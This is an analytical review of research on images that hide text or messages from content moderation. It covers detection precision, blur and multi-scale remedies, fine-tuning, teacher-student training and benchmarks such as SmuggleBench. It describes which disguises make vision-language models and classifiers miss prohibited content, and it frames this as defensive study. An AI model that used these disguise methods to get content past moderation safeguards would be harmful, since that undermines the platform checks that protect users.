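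A classifier cannot distinguish these motives by the disguise alone. A detector that finds drug advertisements in squint text could also find a banned political slogan, so better detection would help censors as well as moderators.

### Ten million pictures a day

Suppose a platform receives 10 million images a day and 100 of them are disguised. At the yield in the first row of the attempts table, making those 100 took about 120 attempts. The platform's detector catches 90 per cent of disguised images (its detection rate, or recall) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest (its false positive rate). Each day it catches 90 disguised images and wrongly flags about 100,000 of the other 9,999,900.

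The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of uploads that are disguised, r the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Here it is 0.09 per cent, or one correct flag in about 1,100. If a reviewer needs ten seconds per picture, checking a day's flags takes about 278 hours, the work of 35 people on eight-hour shifts. Each disguised image that they confirm costs about three hours.

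The result depends heavily on how common disguised images are. The next table uses the same detector but replaces the assumed share with the rates that Yuan and colleagues found.

| Share of images disguised | Disguised per 10 million | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (assumed) | 100 | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| 6 in 80,000 (popular tweets) | 750 | 675 | 99,993 | 0.7% |
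| 4,353 in 4,042,698 (Tieba and Weibo) | 10,768 | 9,691 | 99,892 | 8.8% |

Even at the highest rate, more than nine in ten flags are wrong. In the first row, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for half the flags to be right. Qwen3-VL-235B's false positive rate on harmless pictures in SmuggleBench was 1.5 per cent, more than 1,600 times higher.

Published precision figures can make this problem hard to see. Yuan and colleagues report 91 per cent precision for their detector on a test set in which half the pictures were disguised advertisements. The detector wrongly flagged 21 of the other 250 pictures, or 8.4 per cent. At that rate it would have flagged about 340,000 images in the whole collection, but the researchers report only 4,353 finds. The other test pictures must have been unusually difficult, or people removed most of the false alarms before the final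 count.

The detector also takes time to run. On one computer with a single graphics card, the two stages that look for promotional text and explicit content took about 221 minutes for 10,000 images. Ten million images a day would have required about 153 such computers. Today's hardware is faster, but a platform still has to examine every picture to find the few that are disguised. It can reduce the work by examining only pictures from new accounts, for example, where disguises may be more common, but it will miss some elsewhere.

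### What limits the maker

A disguised image also has to remain recognisable to its intended viewers, and even Qu and colleagues' annotators, who were looking for messages, missed more than half of the readable words at first glance. An advertiser who distorts a picture too strongly loses the viewers it was meant to attract. Because the maker has to leave something recognisable, Yuan and colleagues designed their detector to look for contact details and then examine each person in the picture separately.

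A disguise that works can become easier to catch with reuse. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) found that WeChat keeps an index of hashes, short fingerprints computed from files, and blocks known pictures in chats in real time. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) notes that repeating the same text on many different pictures may also alert a person or program checking uploads. Blocking all pictures with text is impractical because about half the images in one widely used collection contain some.

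Gilmer and colleagues give a more general reason why easily made disguises may not last. If the method for making them does not depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples and train a new model on them. Ignoring the defender's model saves the maker effort, but it also means the method does not adapt to that model. *Xuanwu* (2026), which describes a moderation model for industrial use, includes a picture with hundreds of irrelevant characters around a hidden contact address. The model extracts the address and classifies the picture as a violation. This selected example shows that a known disguise can fail, but not how often the model succeeds.

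Makers can respond by varying an image. In the largest campaign that Yuan and colleagues found, 1,238 of 1,325 pictures were differently distorted versions of the same image. Exact fingerprint matching would have missed each new version, though software that compares pictures by similarity might have linked them.

Even if a disguised advertisement is eventually caught, it may also stay online long enough to be useful to the advertiser. *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter* (2024) followed posts that used coded words, popular hashtags or messages placed outside the main text. Almost 80 per cent of the posts were gone after six months, but 90 per cent were still online after two months. Not all of these posts were disguised images, and the figures do not measure how many customers they reached.

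## How well detection can be repaired

Blurring a picture before a classifier judges it takes almost no computation and can bring out a hidden message. *Illusory VQA* (2024) applied a fixed blur filter to scenes with hidden digits, clothes and animals. Qu and colleagues compared many ways of altering their hateful scenes, including shrinking, greyscale conversion and edge detection. A blur followed by histogram equalisation worked best, raising the share of scenes flagged by GPT-4o from 3 to 70 per cent and by Q16 from 21 to 82 per cent.

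Histogram equalisation spreads out brightness values that lie close together. It replaces each pixel's value with

255 × (share of pixels that are equally dark or darker)

Suppose a blurred picture has only two shades, 120 in a letter H that covers 30 per cent of the area and 130 everywhere else. Histogram equalization changes the H to 255 × 0.3, or about 77, and the background to 255, so the difference grows from 10 brightness steps to 178. In a sharp picture, it would also amplify the texture, so it makes sense to blur first.

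These scores give the share of hateful pictures detected, with no matching figure for harmless ones. Part of the gain could come from classifiers tending to flag any blurred, high-contrast picture. This is a greater concern for Q16, which had wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the scenes with hidden digits even without a blur.

Chen and Soydaner did include harmless digit scenes when they tested fixed filters. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless pictures that pass. A program that flags everything scores 50 per cent. With the filters, balanced accuracy reached at most about 60 per cent, the score of a detector that catches 80 per cent of the hateful scenes but also flags 60 per cent of the harmless ones. The tests used a CLIP encoder, so GPT-4o might do better, but a filter that makes a message visible evidently does not ensure that the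 picture is classified correctly.

A fixed blur can also destroy ordinary text. When Tu and colleagues applied the same combination, Qwen3-VL-8B read 39.6 per cent of the characters hidden in scenes, up from 3.8 per cent, but its score on small, plain characters fell from 97.1 to 10.0 per cent. A platform that checked only the blurred copies would miss small print its model can now read.

### Two tests of shrinking

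*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) reports that shrinking the pictures almost solves the problem. It introduces HC-Bench, a set of 112 scenes with hidden text or objects, and tests eleven models on it. No model recognised more than 11 per cent of the texts or objects at full size, but every model recognised at least 91 per cent in small copies. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues tested four newer models on reduced copies of the hidden-text pictures and got far lower scores.

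| | SemVink | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eleven, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3-VL-235B |
| Pictures | 56 with text, 56 with objects | The 56 with text |
| Size of the copies | 32 to 128 pixels | An eighth of the width and height, or 40 by 40 pixels |
| Question | A direct question, then one that names the answer | An instruction to copy out the text |
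| Scoring | Exact text or general type of object, checked by people | Share of pictures whose text the model read |
| Result | 91 to 100 per cent | 8.9 to 33.9 per cent |

The object pictures do not explain the gap, because SemVink's scores on text alone also range from 91 to 100 per cent. The choice of models probably does not explain it either, since Qwen2-VL 7B scored 100 per cent on text in the first test and its much larger successor scored between 25.0 and 28.6 per cent in the second.

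Size may account for some of the difference. The originals measure between 512 and 1,440 pixels, so reducing them to an eighth gives 64 to 180 pixels, which largely overlaps with SemVink's range. But Li, Cai and Wang chose that range after trying several sizes on a single picture of the words "New York", and the best size probably varies from picture to picture. If they picked a suitable size for each picture, their models had an advantage over models that received every picture reduced by the same factor.

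The questions differed much more. If a model failed to answer the direct question, Li, Cai and Wang asked whether a particular word, such as "POLO", was in the image, so the model only had to confirm it. At full size, this hint rarely helped, so the models did not agree with every suggestion. In a small copy, however, a few soft strokes might be enough for a model to confirm a word it could not have read unaided. Every picture in HC-Bench has hidden content, so nobody knows how often the models would have confirmed a word that was not there.

 

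The hint is probably the main cause of the gap. Without a hint, even people read only about a third of the texts, yet LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small, early model, reached 91 per cent with one. Moderators don't know the hidden word in advance, so the lower figures are the better guide to moderation. Repeating the first test without the hint, and with some absent words added, would show how much the hint contributed.

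Shrinking the images still helps some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro read 3 of the 56 texts at full size and 19 at an eighth of that size. On the squint texts from real moderation cases, copies at an eighth of full size raised the reading scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B by about ten points each, while the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra hardly changed. Shrinking should also help with character mosaics, because Hua and West found that models detected more of the large words at small sizes.

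### Several views at once

A system can give the model several copies of an image instead of choosing one size. Tu and colleagues filter a different amount of fine detail out of each copy, shrink it by a different amount and place it on a white background of the original size. Strong filtering brings out large characters, and mild filtering preserves small ones. With these copies, Qwen3-VL-8B read 77.2 per cent of the characters hidden in scenes, about twice as many as with the fixed blur. It still read 97.9 per cent of the small, plain characters.

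Each extra copy is as large as the original, so processing it takes the vision encoder about as much computing time as processing the original. The copies can also lower a model's accuracy on other tasks. When Peng and colleagues added one reduced copy to each picture, Qwen3.5-9B's reading score on squint text more than doubled, but its accuracy on questions about diagrams fell from 86.7 to 52.4 per cent.

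Chen and Soydaner use seven views and compare them with a library of known messages. The views include the original, a blurred version, one that emphasises edges and three that separate dark areas from light ones. Software makes the same seven views of each message in the library. A small network then gives each view of the upload a weight, and the match with a library message is

S = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α₇s₇

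where s is the similarity between one view of the upload and the same view of the message, and α is the weight of that view. With only two views, suppose the original has a weight of 0.2 and the blurred version 0.8. If their similarities to the word NO are 0.1 and 0.7, the match is 0.02 + 0.56, or 0.58. If their similarities to GO are 0.3 and 0.4, that match is 0.38, so the system picks NO. Another small network uses the weighted views to decide whether the content is harmful.

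This system reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2 per cent. A version trained only on the original view reached 79.5 per cent, so both the training and the extra views contributed. The test used messages absent from the training pictures, which is stricter than testing new pictures of familiar messages. But all the harmless scenes hid digits, so a system could do well on them partly by learning what digits look like, and might still flag a scene that hides a harmless word such as HELLO.

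### Prompts that ask for more reasoning

Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-235B detailed instructions to inspect each SmuggleBench picture and decode its text before classifying it. On the six kinds of disguise meant to defeat perception, the average attack success rate fell from 90.4 to 82.7 per cent. On generated illusions it stayed at 99.0 per cent. The false positive rate rose from 1.5 to 4.2 per cent, which would mean 270,000 more false flags per ten million harmless uploads.

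Some of the improvement seems to come from the model flagging pictures more readily. With handwritten messages, attack success fell by 7 percentage points even though the model extracted the text from slightly fewer pictures. Attack success fell most for visual puzzles, from 91 to 76 per cent. Reasoning should help with these because the model can often read the fragments and only has to put them together.

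In tests by Tu and colleagues, reasoning made almost no difference to how well models did on hidden characters. Qwen3-VL-8B's score went from 3.8 to 3.9 per cent, and GLM-4.5V's from 4.9 to 4.7.

Solved examples in the prompt did not help. Li, Zhou and colleagues gave three models three examples each, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B's score on scene-formed words rose only from 0.56 to 0.57 per cent. For the other two models, the paper's table lists the same six scores, to two decimal places, with and without examples. Examples would be unlikely to leave every score unchanged, so this may be a copying error.

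### Training on disguised images

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of a particular task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B on half of their disguised and harmless pictures and tested it on the other half. The attack success rate fell from 95.0 to 13.5 per cent, a far larger drop than any prompt achieved.

However, the model improved much less at reading the hidden text than at flagging the images. Its text extraction rate rose by only 10.1 points, to 34.9 per cent. It flagged 84.6 per cent of the generated illusions but extracted the text from only 9.0 per cent, so it flagged at least 75 per cent of them without extracting the whole message. Li and colleagues infer that it mainly learned the visual style of the disguises. If so, it may flag a forest that spells a harmless word such as HELLO as readily as one that spells a prohibited message.

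Qu and colleagues trained a classifier on their hateful scenes and about 1,500 illusions that hid digits, apples, chairs and other harmless content. They tried two training methods, and neither exceeded 64 per cent accuracy when they left CLIP's encoder unchanged. When they retrained the encoder as well, the better method reached 93.8 per cent, which supports the view that much of the problem lies in the encoder.

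That classifier caught 94.7 per cent of the hateful scenes, and 93.1 per cent of its flags were correct. Because the two classes were about equally large, its false positive rate was approximately

0.947 × (1 − 0.931) / 0.931 = 0.070

or 7.0 per cent. The next table compares this with the other remedies for which a false positive rate is available.

| Remedy | Disguised images caught (%) | Harmless images wrongly flagged (%) | Harmless images in the test |
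|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed reasoning prompt, Qwen3-VL-235B | 16.8 | 4.2 | Pictures from the web |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.5 | 8.2 | Pictures from the web |
| Retrained CLIP classifier | 94.7 | 7.0 | Illusions with harmless content |
| Seven views and a message library | about 96 | 9.4 | Scenes with hidden digits |

The last two rates should not be applied to ordinary uploads, because harmless illusions are much harder than holiday photos to tell from hateful illusions. The fine-tuned model's 8.2 per cent is more worrying, because the same model wrongly flagged only 1.6 per cent of such pictures before training. Where disguised images are rare, the extra false alarms from a rise of this size would far outnumber the extra disguised images found.

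Li, Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence that training can teach a model to read hidden words. They retrained only the vision encoders of two models, using 500 posts for each type of hidden word. The table gives the percentage of words that each model read.

| Model | Object-formed | Scene-formed | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before | 70.4 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, after | 97.8 | 89.3 | 76.4 |
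| LLaVA-1.5 7B, before | 54.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, after | 82.4 | 68.1 | 58.2 |

Qwen gained about 62.6 points and LLaVA 49.3. The average over both models and all three types was 55.94 points, which the paper's abstract wrongly gives as Qwen's gain. Retraining only the early layers of Qwen's encoder worked almost as well as retraining all of it.

Scores on MM-Vet, a benchmark of general skills with pictures and text, changed little, so the gains did not come with an obvious loss on other tasks. But the experiment cannot measure a false positive rate because every post in the dataset is harmful. The models had also trained on every type of hidden word in the test.

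### A teacher with a second view

Peng and colleagues wanted a model that could read squint text in the original picture, without extra copies. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B, the student, with the help of a second copy, the teacher:

1. The student receives the original picture and writes an answer, which may be wrong.
2. The teacher receives the original, a copy at an eighth of the width and height, and the correct text.
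3. At each point in the student's answer, both models assign probabilities to the possible next tokens.
4. Software measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and adjusts the student to reduce the difference. The teacher stays the same.
5. The student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The measure in step 4 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P stands for the teacher's probabilities, Q for the student's and M for the average of the two, it is

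JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

With this logarithm, the divergence is 0 if the two models give identical probabilities and 1 if they have no possible token in common. Suppose a village scene spells NO. The student gives a probability of 0.8 to answering that there is no text and 0.2 to starting with the letter N, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.40. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.01.

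Ordinary fine-tuning treats every token except the correct one as equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities show which alternatives are plausible, for example that a round letter could be an O or a Q but is unlikely to be an X. The teacher also responds to the student's own output, so the student gets corrections to its own mistakes.

The student's reading score on the moderation pictures rose from 26.50 to 88.61, ten points below the human score. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 72.47. The synthetic training pictures contained none of the complete texts in the test, so the student could not have succeeded by memorising those texts.

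The teacher needed both the correct text and the small copy. Its student scored 41.79 when the teacher had only the text, and 54.68 when it had only the copy. An examination of 123 cases suggests why the text alone was not enough. In each, the untrained student was about to report that a picture with text had none. The teacher still favoured that empty answer in 106 of these cases when given only the correct text, and in 5 when given both.

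It is less clear how much the content of the small copy matters. When the researchers gave the teacher the correct text with a small copy of a different picture, the student still scored 78.60. Using the right copy adds ten points, but the wrong one was enough for most of the improvement over the text-only teacher. Perhaps a second picture of any kind makes the teacher less likely to accept an empty answer.

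The training made the model slightly worse at other tasks. On OCRBench, a text-reading test scored out of 1,000, its score fell from 879 to 833. Its accuracy on questions about scanned documents fell from 95.9 to 93.0 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered both results much further, to 722 and 64.7 per cent.

It is still unclear how often the trained model finds text where there is none. The training material included 1,267 pictures without text, for which the correct answer was an empty list. But every picture in the main test contains text, so the score of 88.61 does not measure false positives.

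The student also improved on pictures from other collections. It read 44.6 per cent of the HC-Bench texts, up from 1.8 per cent and more than the two human readers managed. But on the faintest of a series of synthetic pictures, it did no better than the untrained model.

Another model, InternVL 3.5 8B, improved from 12.07 to 73.37 with the same method. The smaller Ministral 3 3B reached only 12.51, compared with 48.11 after ordinary fine-tuning. The method needs a teacher that can use the correct text as a hint, and Ministral's often failed to do so. In one case, the text was a person's name, and the teacher described a book instead.

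### One tool for each disguise

Thoughtworks' *Seeing beyond the pixels* describes Illusion-Guard, a system that uses a small classifier to identify which of six types of disguise a picture uses. Software then alters the picture with the tool for that type, and a vision-language model receives the result with instructions to describe the visible strokes and read the text.

| Type of disguise | Tool | Accuracy (%) |
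|---|---|---|
| Text in broad light and dark | Shrink, blur and raise contrast | 92.08 |
| Hybrid of coarse text and fine detail | Make one soft and one sharp view | 87.08 |
| Transparent layers | Show on white and on black | 97.92 |
| Text behind stripes | Remove the stripes' frequency | 89.58 |
| Squeezed letters | Stretch the picture | 96.25 |
| Incomplete outlines | Strengthen the outlines | 75.42 |

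The six scores in the table average 89.72 per cent. The page also lists an average accuracy of 91.46 per cent "across all classes", with no explanation of the difference, so 89.72 per cent is safer to use.

Thoughtworks compared Illusion-Guard with four fine-tuned VLMs, the best of which averaged 75.4 per cent. Illusion-Guard averaged higher because it did better on hybrid images, squeezed letters and text formed by broad areas of light and dark. Qwen2-VL 7B did better on stripes (98.3 per cent) and incomplete outlines (93.3 per cent), so separate tools are not better for every disguise.

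The test included safe pictures, so flagging everything would not have produced a high score. But accuracy combines missed messages with false positives, and the page does not report them separately. If half the pictures were safe, an accuracy of 89.72 per cent would be consistent with a false positive rate anywhere from 0 to about 21 per cent.

The classifier, as described, has no category for ordinary pictures. It must assign a holiday photo to one of the six disguises, and the system then alters the photo with the tool for that disguise. A new disguise would also go to one of the existing tools. Thoughtworks acknowledges that the tools may fail on unfamiliar or mixed disguises, and that the data are mostly English and include few real examples.

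### Models that choose their own zoom

*VACoT* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train a VLM to choose and request changes to a picture while it works on an answer. The reward also discourages needless changes, which would slow the system down. The paper reports strong results on AdvOCR, its own collection of difficult text pictures, where leading models fail without such changes.

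Peng and colleagues' scores on AdvOCR show why a choice of reductions could be useful, since no single reduction suited both models. GPT-6 Astra read 11.1 per cent of the texts in the original pictures, none in copies at an eighth of the width and height, and 44.4 per cent in copies of 40 by 40 pixels. Claude Opus 5 read 33.3 per cent in the one-eighth copies and 22.2 per cent in the 40-by-40 copies. All the published scores are multiples of 1/27, so the comparison may rest on as few as 27 pictures.

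The student model that had learned from a teacher read 66.7 per cent of the same texts in the original images. It does not have to choose when to zoom, which may be an advantage in moderation, because a model with a zoom tool has no reason to use it on a village scene unless it first detects that the scene might contain something else.

### The displayed picture and human reviewers

When a file looks different in different programs, detection can be repaired by classifying what viewers will see. The transparency tool in Illusion-Guard does this for partly transparent images. A dark, partly transparent H is visible on a white page but disappears on a black one, so the tool produces both versions. A platform can do the same with its own page colours and image software. It could also check the thumbnails it shows, which would give it a smaller copy of every profile photo with little extra work.

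This check would address the two-picture files that Shen and colleagues made, as long as the platform opens them the same way its users' programs do. It would not help with a mosaic or a pasted label.

Human reviewers can read most disguised images. A moderation tool could show them a small, blurred copy beside each original, with an instruction to look for text. The experiments by Qu and colleagues and by Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that both the copy and the instruction would help. Review cannot replace detection, though, because reviewers see only the pictures that software or users have flagged.

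### Unfamiliar disguises and makers who adapt

Most of these experiments tested new examples of familiar kinds of disguise. Both halves of SmuggleBench contain the same nine kinds, so its fine-tuning result does not show how well a model would detect a tenth. The tests by Chen and Soydaner used unfamiliar messages in familiar kinds of scene. Peng and colleagues went furthest, training on synthetic pictures and testing on real moderation cases and other collections, though nearly all of these also hide content in the shapes and shading of a scene.

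A stronger test would be to train a model on eight of SmuggleBench's nine kinds of disguise, test it on the ninth, and repeat until each kind has been left out once. A model that has learned only the style of its training pictures should do badly on the kind left out, while one that has learned to read difficult text should keep more of its gains.

In none of the tests above could people see the repaired detector's verdicts and change their pictures in response. The advertisers that Yuan and colleagues studied already varied their images, so a detection rate on a fixed collection probably overstates how well a remedy would work after a few months of use. A fairer trial would ask participants to hide a harmless word such as NO, let them revise their pictures after each verdict, and count an evasion only if other people could still read the word. It would also include hidden messages that the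 detector should allow, so that it could not score well by flagging every illusion.
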